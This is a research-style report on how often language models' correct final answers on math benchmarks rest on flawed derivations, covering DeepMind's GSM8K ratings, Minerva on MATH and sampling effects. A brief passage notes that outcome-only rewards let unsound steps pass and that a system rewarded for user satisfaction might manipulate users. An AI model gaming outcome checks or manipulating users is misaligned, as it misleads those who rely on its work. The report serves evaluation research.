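# How often correct final answers rest on flawed derivations in math benchmarks

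## What it means for a correct answer to rest on a flawed derivation

A math benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers that researchers use to measure how well a language model does mathematics. The model writes out a solution in steps and ends with an answer. Most benchmarks count the solution as right if the final answer matches the answer key, without anyone reading the steps. A solution can therefore earn full credit even if it contains a false statement, omits a necessary argument, or relies on a theorem that does not exist.

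Since 2022, several research groups have had annotators read solutions with correct final answers line by line. The annotators found flaws in anywhere from a few percent to more than half of these solutions, depending on the problems, the models and how strict the annotators were. This report uses three terms to compare these results. Final-answer accuracy is the fraction of problems on which the model's final answer matches the key. An answer-correct solution is one whose final answer matches the key, whether or not its steps are valid. A sound solution is an answer-correct solution in which annotators found no disqualifying flaw.

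### Scoring by the final answer

When every answer is a whole number, as in grade-school word problems, a program can compare two strings. Competition problems need more care because their answers may be fractions, intervals or long expressions. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, have the model put its final answer inside a box command in LaTeX, the typesetting language. Their program reads what is in the box, ignores spaces, accepts an answer with or without units, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number, and looks for an exact match. *Skywork-Math* (2024) reports that different extraction rules can shift measured accuracy on these problems by up to 5%.

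Later benchmarks refined the comparison further. *OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) accepts a number that matches the key to within a tiny tolerance, and checks a formula by using algebra software to subtract it from the reference formula and test whether the difference is zero. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) found the olympiad answers in *Omni-MATH* too varied for fixed rules, so they give a second language model, GPT-4o, the problem, the reference answer and the model's whole solution, but ask it only whether the solution's answer agrees with the reference.

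Answer matching checks only the final answer of a solution, and benchmarks use it mostly because of cost. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, describe it as efficient, inexpensive and fully automated, whereas checking a derivation takes a person who can follow it. Answer matching also limits what a benchmark can ask, because a proof has no final answer to match. He and colleagues left their 1,748 theorem-proving problems out of the automatic scoring because they had no accurate way to grade them.

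### Five problem sets

Five collections of problems supply most of the evidence. The easiest, GSM8K, has 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*). MATH, by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, rated 1 to 5 for difficulty. The AIME is a real exam for strong American high-school students. It has 15 questions in three hours, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA).

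OlympiadBench contains 8,476 problems in mathematics and physics. Its name is a little misleading, since about two thirds of them are at the level of the Chinese college entrance exam and the rest come from competitions. Omni-MATH has 4,428 competition problems, ranging from introductory contests to the International Mathematical Olympiad, on a difficulty scale that runs up to 10. The order of these benchmarks by difficulty is rough. For instance, Hendrycks and colleagues place AIME problems at level 5 of MATH, so the top level of MATH overlaps with the whole of AIME.

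### How a right answer survives a wrong step

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a DeepMind paper by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), contains a well-known example based on a GSM8K problem. Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every 2 days. He uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day, so the correct answer is 12.

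The model's first step correctly calculates 3 × 2 = 6 masks per day. Its second step multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12, but the reason given is that "there are 2 days in a day", which is false. Multiplying by 2 is correct because the question covers two days, and the false statement happens to supply the same number. The arithmetic is therefore the same as in a correct solution, and the solution passes because 12 matches the answer key.

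Uesato and colleagues call the example "lemon-picked", meaning that they chose it for being bad. It came from a model trained with rewards only for right final answers, so that training did not penalize nonsensical sentences. The sentence may just be clumsy English for "there are 2 days in the period", and the computation that produced the 12 may have been sound. Uesato and colleagues warn that the written steps need not represent the network's internal reasoning. However, annotators can judge only the text, and a pupil learning from the solution would have only the text too.

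Sometimes a flawed derivation gives the correct answer because many different intermediate values lead to the same final answer. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model has to find the integer part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculates the sum as about 3.31758 instead of about 3.847, but correctly answers 3 because both values have the same integer part. In another, the problem asks for the units digit of an enormous tower of powers of 24. The model misreads the definition and builds a tower of the wrong height, but still gets the correct digit because any such tower ends in 6.

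### False, unjustified and invented steps

These steps are all false. An unjustified step may well be true, but it does not follow from what comes before it. Wang and colleagues give a good example. The problem asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|, given that f(x) = ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for all x from 0 to 1. The model's solution uses the phrase "let's assume" to set f(0) = 1, f(1) = 1 and f(1/2) = −1, solves for a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and adds their absolute values to get 17. It then checks that this polynomial satisfies the constraint and gives 17 as the maximum.

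The maximum is 17, but the model's solution shows only that 17 is attainable, not that no other polynomial does better. The missing argument is short. The coefficient a equals 2f(0) + 2f(1) − 4f(1/2), so its size is at most 8; a similar formula bounds b by 8; and c is f(0), so its size is at most 1. Without these bounds, the solution is a lucky guess plus a check that the guess is consistent. In a more extreme case from the same paper, a solution to an AIME problem has seven headings, each announcing a calculation ("Derive a formula", "Simplify the formula") that the model never carries out. The solution then states the correct answer, 245.

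An invented step rests on a condition, theorem or result that appears in neither the problem nor the literature. A model might treat a triangle as right-angled when the problem gives no such condition, or cite a plausibly named lemma that no one has proved. Papers often call this hallucination, and He and colleagues noticed it occasionally in correct responses on OlympiadBench. Invented steps can be hard to distinguish from unjustified ones. The three values that the model assumed for f, for example, could also count as invented conditions. Wang and colleagues put unjustified assumptions and conditions absent from the problem into one category, "logical error", while other studies divide the categories differently.

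### Why annotators stop at the first wrong step

Annotators usually mark only the earliest step they consider wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that after an error, it is unclear what it would mean for a later step to be right. If a model computes x = 2 where it should have x = 3, the next line may follow every rule of algebra and still use the wrong number.

A solution from the DeepMind study shows how hard it can be to decide which steps in a flawed derivation are errors. A leaking boat takes on 2 liters of water for every 10 feet that its owner rows, and she is 80 feet from shore, so the boat will take on 16 liters. The model finds the 80 feet correctly, but then writes that the boat takes in 0.2 liters for every 10 feet, which is actually the amount for every foot. The annotator marked that step. Later, the model multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gets 1.6. The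 product should be 16, but 1.6 liters is the amount that follows from the false claim of 0.2 liters per 10 feet. The model concludes that the boat took in 1.6 liters, and on the next line gives its final answer as 16. Careful readers could disagree about which of these later lines are errors, but they would easily agree that the first error is the claim of 0.2 liters per 10 feet.

Because of this convention, the data record only whether a solution has a flaw and where the first one occurs, not how many flaws there are or whether a second mistake cancelled the first.

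### The flawed share

The quantity that most of these studies report, under various names, is the flawed share:

flawed share = (flawed answer-correct solutions) ÷ (all answer-correct solutions)

Uesato and colleagues call the share of correct answers that rest on flawed derivations the trace error rate. Zheng and colleagues call it the process error rate, and Wang and colleagues call it the false positive rate. The calculation excludes solutions with wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues exclude them because wrong answers are easy to detect and discard, so the errors that matter are those that remain after that check.

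Another way to express the problem is to subtract full-solution accuracy, the fraction of problems with a sound solution, from final-answer accuracy. Suppose a model gets 80 right answers on a benchmark of 100 problems, and 60 of those 80 solutions are sound. Its final-answer accuracy is 80% and its full-solution accuracy is 60%, a gap of 20 percentage points. The flawed share of right answers is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

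The gap equals the flawed share multiplied by final-answer accuracy, so on hard problems it can be small even when the flawed share is high. If a model gets 10 of 100 problems right and 5 of those solutions are flawed, the gap is only 5 points, but half of the correct answers rest on flawed derivations. When a paper reports a small gap on a difficult benchmark, readers have to divide it by final-answer accuracy to find the flawed share.

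The name "false positive rate" is itself confusing, because statisticians already use it for something else. In statistics, a false positive is the rejection of a true hypothesis, and the rate is the number of these rejections divided by the number of cases in which the hypothesis was true. Here the hypothesis would be "this solution is flawed", and a matching answer counts as rejecting it. The invented benchmark has 40 flawed solutions, of which 20 reached the right answer and 20 reached a wrong one. Every solution with a wrong answer is counted as flawed because a derivation without any wrong step should not end in a wrong answer, although Zheng and colleagues found exceptions in fewer than 1% of cases and discarded them. The statistician's false positive rate is therefore 20 out of 40, or 50%.

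The 25% that the math papers would report is the share of correct answers that rest on flawed derivations. *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, a paper on statistical testing, defines this ratio of false rejections to total rejections as the false discovery proportion. Hemerik (2026) notes in *Multiple Testing* that "false discovery" is another name for a false positive. In this example, reading the 25% as the chance that a flawed solution passes the answer check would be wrong by a factor of two.

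### Sampling and training terms

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can produce many different solutions to one problem. Several common practices make use of this, including Pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N sampled solutions has the right final answer. A larger N gives lucky guesses more chances to count. Someone guessing random integers from 0 to 999 would have a 0.1% chance of getting a given AIME question right in one try, but about a 23% chance of getting it right at least once in 256 tries.

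Best-of-N also samples N solutions, but keeps only the one that a scoring model rates highest. Cobbe and colleagues did this with 100 solutions per problem. The scoring model is usually a reward model, which is trained to score solutions or single steps, either to select outputs or to train another model. Its training labels can come from people who judge each step or, with less work, from the answer key. Cobbe and colleagues used the answer key, and acknowledged that some of the solutions they labeled correct had reached the answer "using flawed reasoning".

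Final-answer reinforcement learning rewards a model only for reaching the right final answer. In Uesato and colleagues' version, the model writes 96 solutions to each training problem, a program keeps those whose answers match the key, the model trains on them, and the cycle repeats. The face-mask solution would pass that filter just as a correct derivation would, and the model would then learn from it.

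## DeepMind's step ratings of grade-school solutions (GSM8K, 2022)

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) made an early count of flawed derivations in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the paper that popularized written reasoning steps. It showed that a large model solves more word problems if its prompt contains a few worked examples with the steps written out. To check whether the model's own steps made sense, the researchers read 50 randomly chosen GSM8K solutions with correct final answers. The solutions came from Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model, which solved only 14.3% of the benchmark's problems.

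The paper's main text counts two of the 50 solutions as coincidences and the other 48 as logically and mathematically correct. The appendix instead lists one lucky solution and five with minor imperfections, while a table caption there puts the number of imperfect solutions at seven. The flawed share was therefore 2% or 4% if only wrong reasoning counts, and 12% or 14% if every imperfection counts. Because the sample is very small, the 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 50 is wide, running from about 0.5% to 14%.

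The lucky solution in the appendix is for a problem about 36 penguins. One third of them go swimming, another third go into a cave, and the question is how many are left. The model calculates that 12 went swimming and 12 went into the cave, then answers 12 without subtracting anything. The answer is right because the remaining third is also 12.

One of the "minor" imperfections is arguably more than minor. Grandma Jones cuts 5 pies into 8 pieces each, and 14 pieces remain at the end of the evening. In the model's solution, the guests ate 14 pieces and 40 − 14 = 26 were left, which swaps the two quantities. Wei and colleagues accepted the solution because the math was right and only the meaning was inverted, but a stricter reader would reject it because both statements are false.

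Wei and colleagues thought that models rarely reached the right answer through wrong reasoning on GSM8K because it asks for a number and offers no choices. They found such lucky answers much more likely on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

### How DeepMind collected its ratings

Later in 2022, the DeepMind study introduced above examined the same question on a larger scale, using trained raters. Uesato and colleagues tested whether a model learns better from feedback on its final answers or on its steps. They built a range of systems from one 70-billion-parameter base model and ran them on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. From each of ten systems, they collected 200 solutions with correct final answers. Two people rated each solution, giving about 4,000 solution ratings in total.

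To qualify, each candidate rater looked for the first major mistake in four solutions and had to match the answer three of the researchers had agreed on for at least three of them. Of the 91 candidates, 21 passed. For each problem, raters then saw the GSM8K reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the model's first step with a major mistake, if there was one.

According to the instructions, a mistake was major if "the information expressed is incorrect" in that step, or if the model could no longer "reach the correct solution without undoing that step". The first criterion matters most here, since the solutions had all reached the correct answer. The inverted pie sentence is false, so it would count as a major mistake. The definition is less clear about missing statements. Every sentence in the penguin solution is true, including the last, so a rater who applied the definition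 literally could accept it. The two research groups therefore used different criteria, and each could accept a solution that the other would reject.

### Flawed shares of the main systems

The systems differ in how the model learned to write solutions and in how the researchers chose one solution to present. Few-shot prompting puts a few worked examples in the prompt (five in DeepMind's version) without changing the model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the solutions that people wrote for GSM8K's training problems. Final-answer reinforcement learning trains it on its own solutions that reached the correct answer.

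At test time, each DeepMind system wrote 96 solutions per problem. Without a reward model, the researchers took the most common final answer (majority voting) and presented a random solution that ended in it. With a reward model, they weighted each solution by its score, took the answer with the largest total weight, and presented the highest-scoring solution with that answer, a method they call reranking. In the table, an "outcome" reward model learned from the answer key and a "process" reward model learned from human ratings of steps.

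| System | Flawed share | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B, few-shot prompting (earlier work) | 14.0% | 25.6% |
| Few-shot + final-answer reinforcement learning, majority voting | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, majority voting | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Few-shot + final-answer reinforcement learning, outcome reranking | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, outcome reranking | 4.4% | 14.8% |
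| Supervised fine-tuning, process reranking | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Few-shot + reinforcement learning on outcome reward model, outcome reranking | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning + reinforcement learning on outcome reward model, outcome reranking | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The flawed shares for DeepMind's systems are averages over the two raters, who often disagreed. For the system with a 19.8% average, the share was 7.9% counting only solutions in which both raters found a mistake, and 31.7% counting those in which at least one did. Differences between the lowest figures mean little, because with 200 solutions per system, the gap between 3.4% and 4.4% is two solutions.

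The 14.0% for PaLM-540B, a larger Google model, is weaker than the other figures. It has no range between raters, and the ten systems that DeepMind's raters judged all used DeepMind's own base model. Uesato and colleagues credit the number to two earlier papers. One is by Wei and colleagues, who report in a caption that seven of 50 solutions were imperfect, which is exactly 14.0%. The figure probably came from there. If so, it describes LaMDA 137B, not PaLM-540B, and includes minor imperfections that Wei and colleagues were willing to accept. The improvement "from 14.0% to 3.4%" in the DeepMind paper's abstract would then compare two counts made under different rules.

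### Two systems with the same accuracy

The main finding is that the two DeepMind systems that used majority voting without a reward model had similar final-answer error rates but differed in how often their correct answers rested on flawed derivations. Few-shot prompting with final-answer reinforcement learning got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and 19.8% of its correct answers had flawed derivations. Supervised fine-tuning got 22.3% wrong, and 11.4% of its correct answers had flawed derivations.

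Full-solution accuracy, calculated from these figures, is the share of all problems with both a correct answer and a sound solution. The first system answered 76.5% of the problems correctly and had a full-solution accuracy of about 61%. The second answered 77.7% correctly and had a full-solution accuracy of about 69%. The systems differed by roughly one percentage point in final-answer accuracy but by more than seven points in full-solution accuracy.

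Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method teaches. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate steps that people wrote, so its steps tend to be ones that people accept. Final-answer reinforcement learning does not check the steps. It needs only one to four tokens (word fragments) of human-supplied text per problem, whereas a written solution takes hundreds. That is enough to teach the model to get answers right, but it does not reward the model for writing sentences such as the one about the face masks correctly.

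It is harder to say how much of the 19.8% came from the reinforcement learning itself, because Uesato and colleagues had no one rate the model with few-shot prompting alone. They mention that its early solutions contained many flawed steps, which suggests that some of the flaws predated the training. They also applied final-answer reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned model, where a before-and-after comparison is possible. Final-answer error fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while the flawed share rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, an increase that was not statistically significant. The results therefore show that training on final answers did not produce sound steps in a model that had seen almost no human solutions, but they do not show that it damaged the steps of a model already trained on human solutions.

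### Why reranking lowers the share

Among the fine-tuned model's solutions with correct answers, reranking cut the flawed share from 11.4% to 4.4% with the outcome reward model and to 3.5% with the process reward model. It is not obvious at first why a better way of finding correct answers would lower the share of them that rest on flawed reasoning.

The drop occurs because reranking also chooses among solutions that have the same answer. Suppose 50 of the 96 solutions to a problem end in the correct answer and 6 of those 50 contain a false step. Majority voting presents one of the 50 at random, so it has a 12% chance of presenting a flawed one. Reranking with a reward model that gives sound solutions higher scores will nearly always present one of the other 44. This improves the solution the reader sees without making the model better at writing solutions. The drop probably doesn't come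 from easier problems, since the reranked system answered more problems correctly and the additional ones were presumably among the harder ones.

This works only if the reward model can recognize a sound solution. It is unsurprising that the process reward model can, because it was trained on human labels for 1,560 solutions. The outcome reward model's training labels came only from the answer key, so every step of a flawed solution with the right answer was labeled "correct". Yet when Uesato and colleagues tested it on a separate set of solutions, its judgments matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the answer-based labels only 77% of the time.

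Uesato and colleagues suspect that a reward model can predict whether an answer is right more easily by checking the steps than by solving the problem internally and comparing answers. Because a false step usually leads to a wrong answer, a model that learns to give false steps low scores will predict well, and it will also give low scores to false steps in the few solutions that end correctly. The last step of each solution provides a more direct test, because there the human labels and the final-answer labels differ only for flawed solutions with correct answers. The reward model's predictions at that step still agreed more often with the human labels.

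Reranking helped less when the model was trained using only final answers. It reduced the flawed share from 19.8% to 12.4%, still higher than the fine-tuned model's share without reranking. One possible reason is that each outcome reward model was trained on solutions from the system it would score, so this one's training data included more flawed solutions labeled "correct". When Uesato and colleagues also used the reward model's scores during training, instead of checking answers against the answer key, the share fell to 5.5%. This system still needed no human-written solutions except the five in its prompt.

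The quality of the steps also seems to affect how well wrong answers can be detected. Uesato and colleagues had their systems skip the 30% of problems with the lowest reward-model scores. Final-answer error on the remaining problems fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%, for the fine-tuned model with process reranking, and about threefold for the few-shot model with final-answer reinforcement learning. They think reward-model scores may be a more reliable measure of confidence when correct answers usually come with correct steps, but they did not test this.

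### How often a wrong step leads to a right answer

Uesato and colleagues caution against applying these results too widely. They argue that a wrong step in math seldom leads to the right answer, so rewarding right answers indirectly rewards right steps. They expect this connection to be weaker in other domains. For example, a system rewarded for user satisfaction might raise its ratings by manipulating users.

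For grade-school problems, the argument is convincing, at least for numerical errors. A GSM8K solution is a short chain of arithmetic in which nearly every intermediate result feeds into the next, and the final answer is an integer that has to match exactly. If a model calculates 14 instead of 16, its final answer will usually be wrong too. When the final answer is correct, any remaining flaws are often in the wording. In both the face-mask and the pie solutions, the model performs the right operations on the right numbers but describes them incorrectly.

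The paper prints five randomly chosen flawed solutions from the few-shot model with final-answer reinforcement learning, and their flaws vary. One is the solution to the leaking boat problem. In another problem, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 65, so he is 55 short. The model uses the answer before deriving it, subtracting 55 from 120 to get 65, taking 65 as the number sold, and subtracting that from 120 to get 55. A third problem describes a classroom with 30 boys and one tenth as many nongendered children. The model calls these three children boys, repeats itself for several lines, and then adds up the right numbers.

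The remaining two flaws are hardly errors of reasoning. In one, the rater marked a step where the model's calculator notation shows a price of $0.10 as .1000000000000002. In the other, the rater marked a blank line before the final answer, and Uesato and colleagues say they would have accepted the solution. Five examples are too few for an estimate, but they suggest that the 19.8% includes some solutions most readers would call sound.

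The argument that wrong steps seldom lead to right answers is much weaker for competition problems. A flawed solution can still reach the right answer in the integer-part, units-digit and maximum problems described earlier, and GSM8K has few such problems. The DeepMind study offers no evidence on harder material, because its one test outside GSM8K, on the prealgebra problems of the MATH benchmark, measured only final answers. Later work supports a low figure for GSM8K itself. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues found that 3.5% of correct final answers there rested on flawed derivations.

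### A second reading of GSM8K solutions

Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Challenge LLMs to Reason About Reasoning*, had annotators grade GSM8K solutions for a benchmark, now called MR-GSM8K, that tests whether a language model can grade solutions. They needed reliable human verdicts to compare with the language model's. The solutions came from MetaMath-7B, a small model specialized in math. A solution with a wrong final answer automatically counted as incorrect. If the answer was right, annotators read the whole derivation to decide whether MetaMath-7B had reached it by sensible reasoning.

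*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a more thorough labeling procedure than DeepMind's. Two annotators labeled each solution, a supervisor settled their disagreements, and half of the solutions went through a second round of checks. The benchmark contains 1,418 solutions to GSM8K problems in their original form, of which the annotators judged 693 correct and 725 incorrect.

These totals do not give the share of right answers that rest on flawed derivations, because the 725 also include solutions with wrong answers. Zeng and colleagues aimed for a final-answer accuracy of about 50%, which is too imprecise to separate the two groups. If exactly half of the 1,418 answers were right, 16 of those 709 solutions had flawed derivations, or about 2%. If 55% were right, the share would be about 11%. The released data include separate labels for each solution's answer and derivation, so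 the share can be counted directly.

In their annotation manual, Zeng and colleagues told annotators not to mark a step as an error merely because it was redundant or unnecessary. Under that rule, the DeepMind solution with the blank line would probably not have been marked wrong. They also warned annotators that some of GSM8K's human-written reference solutions reach the correct final answer through incorrect steps.

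## Minerva on the MATH benchmark, and the effect of sampling many solutions (2022 and 2025)

A wrong step has more chances to end in the right answer on competition problems than on grade-school problems. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Google, includes an early count of how often this happens on MATH. The researchers built Minerva, a family of models, by training Google's PaLM models further on mathematical web pages and research papers. The 62-billion-parameter version answered 27.6% of MATH problems correctly with one solution per problem, when the best published result was 6.9%. With majority voting over 256 solutions, it answered 43.4% correctly.

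The researchers then read some of the 62B model's solutions to see how many correct answers came from incomplete or incorrect reasoning. They describe a sample of 100 random questions, 20 from each of MATH's five difficulty levels, with one solution per question. The counts and 95% confidence intervals in the table below assume that they read 20 solutions with correct answers at each level.

| Difficulty level | Reported flawed share | Implied count | 95% interval |
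|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 5% | 0 of 20 | 0–17% |
| 2 | 10% | 2 of 20 | 1–32% |
| 3 | under 5% | 0 of 20 | 0–17% |
| 4 | 15% | 3 of 20 | 3–38% |
| 5 | 30% | 6 of 20 | 12–54% |

The paper mentions 20 questions per level, not 20 correct answers, but the researchers probably drew their sample from questions that the model had answered correctly. At 27.6% accuracy, 20 random questions would yield five or six correct answers, and presumably fewer at level 5, but a share of exactly 30% requires at least ten correct answers. Every reported share is also a multiple of one twentieth, and "under 5%" is a natural way to report zero out of 20. The 30% at level 5 would therefore represent six flawed solutions, or even fewer if the researchers did use random questions.

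The differences between individual levels are too noisy to interpret. For instance, level 2 looks worse than level 3 because of two solutions. When the levels are pooled, two of 60 solutions at levels 1 to 3 are flawed, compared with nine of 40 at levels 4 and 5. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that 8% of the model's correct answers overall rested on flawed derivations. They weighted each difficulty level by how often the model answered correctly there, so the easy levels count for more. Weighting the levels equally gives an average between 11% and 13%, depending on the exact value behind the reported "under 5%". A better model could therefore have a higher overall flawed share without getting worse at any level, because more of its correct answers would come from hard problems.

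### One correct answer in 256 attempts

The 62B model's pass@256 score was 84.5%, almost twice its majority-voting score. The difference comes from about 2,000 of the 5,000 test problems, on which at least one of the 256 solutions had the correct answer but another answer was more common. Lewkowycz and colleagues expected flawed derivations to be most frequent where the correct answer was rarest, so they identified the 270 problems with exactly one correct answer among the samples and read 25 of those solutions.

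The researchers judged 11 of the 25 solutions correct. They also considered the reasoning correct in another four, but these applied formulas without explanation. Four had the right approach with a minor mistake, four used a wrong method, and two depended on a diagram that the model received only as drawing code. The researchers put the flawed share at "roughly 30%", but the last three groups, which they labeled false positives, contain ten of the 25 solutions, or 40%. Excluding the minor mistakes lowers that share to 24%, while counting all ten plus the four unexplained solutions raises it to 56%.

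One of the wrong-method solutions counts the integers from 25 to 250 that are not perfect cubes. The range has 226 integers, four of which are cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so the answer is 222. The model instead cubed the two endpoints, getting 15,625 and 15,625,000. It gave the logarithms of these numbers as 4 and 7 and correctly concluded that there are 7 − 4 + 1 = 4 cubes, although this calculation does not count the cubes in the range.

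One solution in the minor-mistake group contains two errors that cancel. The problem asks for the geometric mean of two numbers whose arithmetic mean is 2700 and whose harmonic mean is 75. The model correctly reduces this to √(2700 × 75), which equals 450. It then replaces 2700 with 30 × 30, which is three times too small, and takes the square root of 5 × 15 as if it were 15 × 15, which is three times too large. In cases like this, Lewkowycz and colleagues could not tell whether the model made two mistakes that cancelled or ignored the first one and relied on the correct parts of its earlier work.

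They were arguably too generous with a trigonometry solution, which they counted as correct but unexplained. The problem asks for sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) × sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4). The model treats the sum of the two arcsines as arcsin 0.9 and the difference as arcsin 0.1, then multiplies 0.9 by 0.1 to get 0.09. Both steps are false, and the true factors are about 0.805 and 0.112. Their product is still exactly 0.09, because sin(x + y) × sin(x − y) always equals (sin x + sin y) × (sin x − sin y). The model may have learned this identity in training, but the solution does not state it.

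### Why rare correct answers are suspect

Suppose that each solution a model writes to a certain problem has a probability s of being sound and a probability f of being flawed but ending in the correct answer. The expected flawed share of the correct answers to that problem is then

f ÷ (s + f)

On an easy problem, a model might reach the correct answer through a sound derivation in 60% of attempts (s) and through a flawed one in 1% (f), so fewer than 2% of its correct answers are flawed. On a problem the model can barely solve, s and f might both be 0.2%. Flawed derivations then reach the correct answer five times less often than on the easy problem, but they account for half of the correct answers. A correct answer that appears once in 256 attempts suggests that s + f is well under 1%, and at that level even a small f can make up a large share of the correct answers.

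Pass@N gives full credit for even one such lucky answer. Majority voting protects against this much better, because a lucky answer gets credit only if it is more common than every wrong answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues chose single-solution accuracy and majority voting as their main measures partly for this reason.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* makes a related argument about computer programs, with unit tests in place of an answer key. Suppose a system keeps sampling until a program passes the tests. More attempts raise the chance that some program will pass, but the chance that the passing program is correct stays at s ÷ (s + f), in the notation above. Beyond a certain point, a weak model therefore cannot catch up with a stronger one by making more attempts.

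### Correcting a pass@N score

Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated how much of the 84.5% pass@256 score would remain without lucky answers. They counted 92% of the problems solved by majority voting (43% of the benchmark) and 70% of those solved only under pass@256 (41%). These come to about 40% and 29% of the benchmark, for a total of roughly 68%, the figure in the paper's main text. The appendix gives 65% for the same sum. Using the 40% flawed share from the researchers' own categories would lower the total to about 64%.

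They regard 68% as a lower bound because they applied the flawed share from the most suspicious 270 problems to all 2,000. Another reason to think the true figure is higher is that the calculation removes problems at the rate at which single solutions are flawed, although a problem deserves credit under pass@256 if even one of its correct answers has a sound derivation. If a model answers a problem correctly in 100 of 256 attempts, at least one of those 100 derivations is very likely to be sound, so the 8% deduction from the majority-voting problems is probably too large.

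A later metric, CoT-Pass@K, applies this principle problem by problem ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines it alongside ordinary pass@K. Let G be the number of solutions sampled for a problem, C the number with a correct answer, and D the number with both a correct answer and correct reasoning. If someone draws K of the G solutions at random, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is

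pass@K = 1 − (G − C choose K) ÷ (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K uses the same formula with D in place of C. Suppose 8 of 256 solutions have the correct answer and 2 of those 8 are sound. With K = 32, pass@K is about 66% and CoT-Pass@K is about 23%. With K = 256, both are 100% because the draw includes every solution. At the largest K, only problems with correct answers but no sound solutions inflate pass@K, even if most correct answers to other problems come from flawed solutions.

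In practice, a language model rather than a person judges the reasoning for CoT-Pass@K. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found that the average gap between pass@K and CoT-Pass@K fell from 19.7 percentage points to 4.1 between two generations of models. According to the paper, the scores have to converge wherever most answers are correct, so the smaller gap is not necessarily evidence of sounder reasoning. Lucky answers remain a concern on harder problems. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) used a statistic called "late spike" to flag suspicious solutions to AIME 2025 problems and found that these solutions could greatly inflate pass@K.

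### A larger test with human readers

Minerva's 25 solutions came from one model and one benchmark. Wang and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China and Microsoft Research Asia studied the effect of sampling with six open models from 2024 and three benchmarks. Three of the models were general-purpose Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and three were Qwen2.5-Math models, specialized in mathematics, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion. The problems were 100 random ones from MATH, all 90 from the AIME exams of 2022 to 2024, and 100 random ones from the part of Omni-MATH that a program can score.

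Annotators read the solutions with correct final answers step by step and rejected those with any of four kinds of error. A "jump in reasoning" leaves out essential steps, and a "logical error" includes misapplied theorems, contradictions, and unjustified or invented steps. The other two kinds are calculation errors and misunderstandings of a concept or of the problem. The annotators were allowed to ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, and they accepted solutions in which the model had noticed and corrected its own mistake. Most of the flaws were logical errors.

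To choose among N solutions, Wang and colleagues used either best-of-N or a weighted vote like the one in DeepMind's reranking. They also tried two search methods that build a solution gradually, with a reward model rating possible next steps. With every method, final-answer accuracy and full-solution accuracy generally rose with N, but a gap remained between them. They conclude that extra sampling does not effectively reduce flawed derivations.

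The persistent gap shows that sampling does not eliminate the problem, but the flawed share could still have fallen. The gap equals the flawed share multiplied by final-answer accuracy, so if accuracy rises from 20% to 30% while the gap stays at 5 points, the flawed share drops from 25% to about 17%.

This result can be consistent with DeepMind's, where reranking cut one model's flawed share from 11.4% to 4.4%, because the two studies made different comparisons. Uesato and colleagues kept the number of samples at 96 and compared selection with and without a reward model, whereas Wang and colleagues always used a reward model and varied the number of samples. A reward model can help avoid flawed solutions without helping much more when it chooses from 256 samples instead of 16. The problems solved only with more samples also tend to be harder, and those samples may include few or no sound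 solutions to them.

### Pass@N against best-of-N

Wang and colleagues found that, for the 72B Qwen model on AIME, pass@N was far above best-of-N when measured by final answers. The gap shrank considerably when annotators excluded flawed solutions, because these made up a much larger share of pass@N's successes than of best-of-N's. Researchers often treat pass@N as a ceiling for best-of-N, since a perfect scoring model would find a correct answer whenever one exists among the N solutions, so the gap measured by final answers looks like room for improvement in the scoring model.

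Part of the apparent room for improvement therefore consisted of problems for which the model had written no sound solution, so even a scoring model that recognized every flaw would have had nothing acceptable to select. Lewkowycz and colleagues interpreted rare correct answers similarly, and here the effect appears in a much stronger model on harder problems.

Best-of-N has a related weakness as a test of reward models, which researchers often rank by the final-answer accuracy of the solutions they select. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that this can penalize a process reward model for detecting flawed steps. A good process reward model should give a low score to a solution that reaches the correct answer through a false step. If it then selects a solution with more convincing steps but a wrong answer, its measured accuracy falls.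 The paper's manual annotation found process errors in a substantial percentage of responses with correct answers.

### Small math models and large general ones

On AIME, the general-purpose Llama models had higher flawed shares than the Qwen math models, regardless of which had higher final-answer accuracy. Even the 1.5B Qwen model had a lower share than the 70B Llama model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the Llama model's more frequent jumps in reasoning and logical errors. The AIME solution with seven headings and no calculations came from the Llama model.

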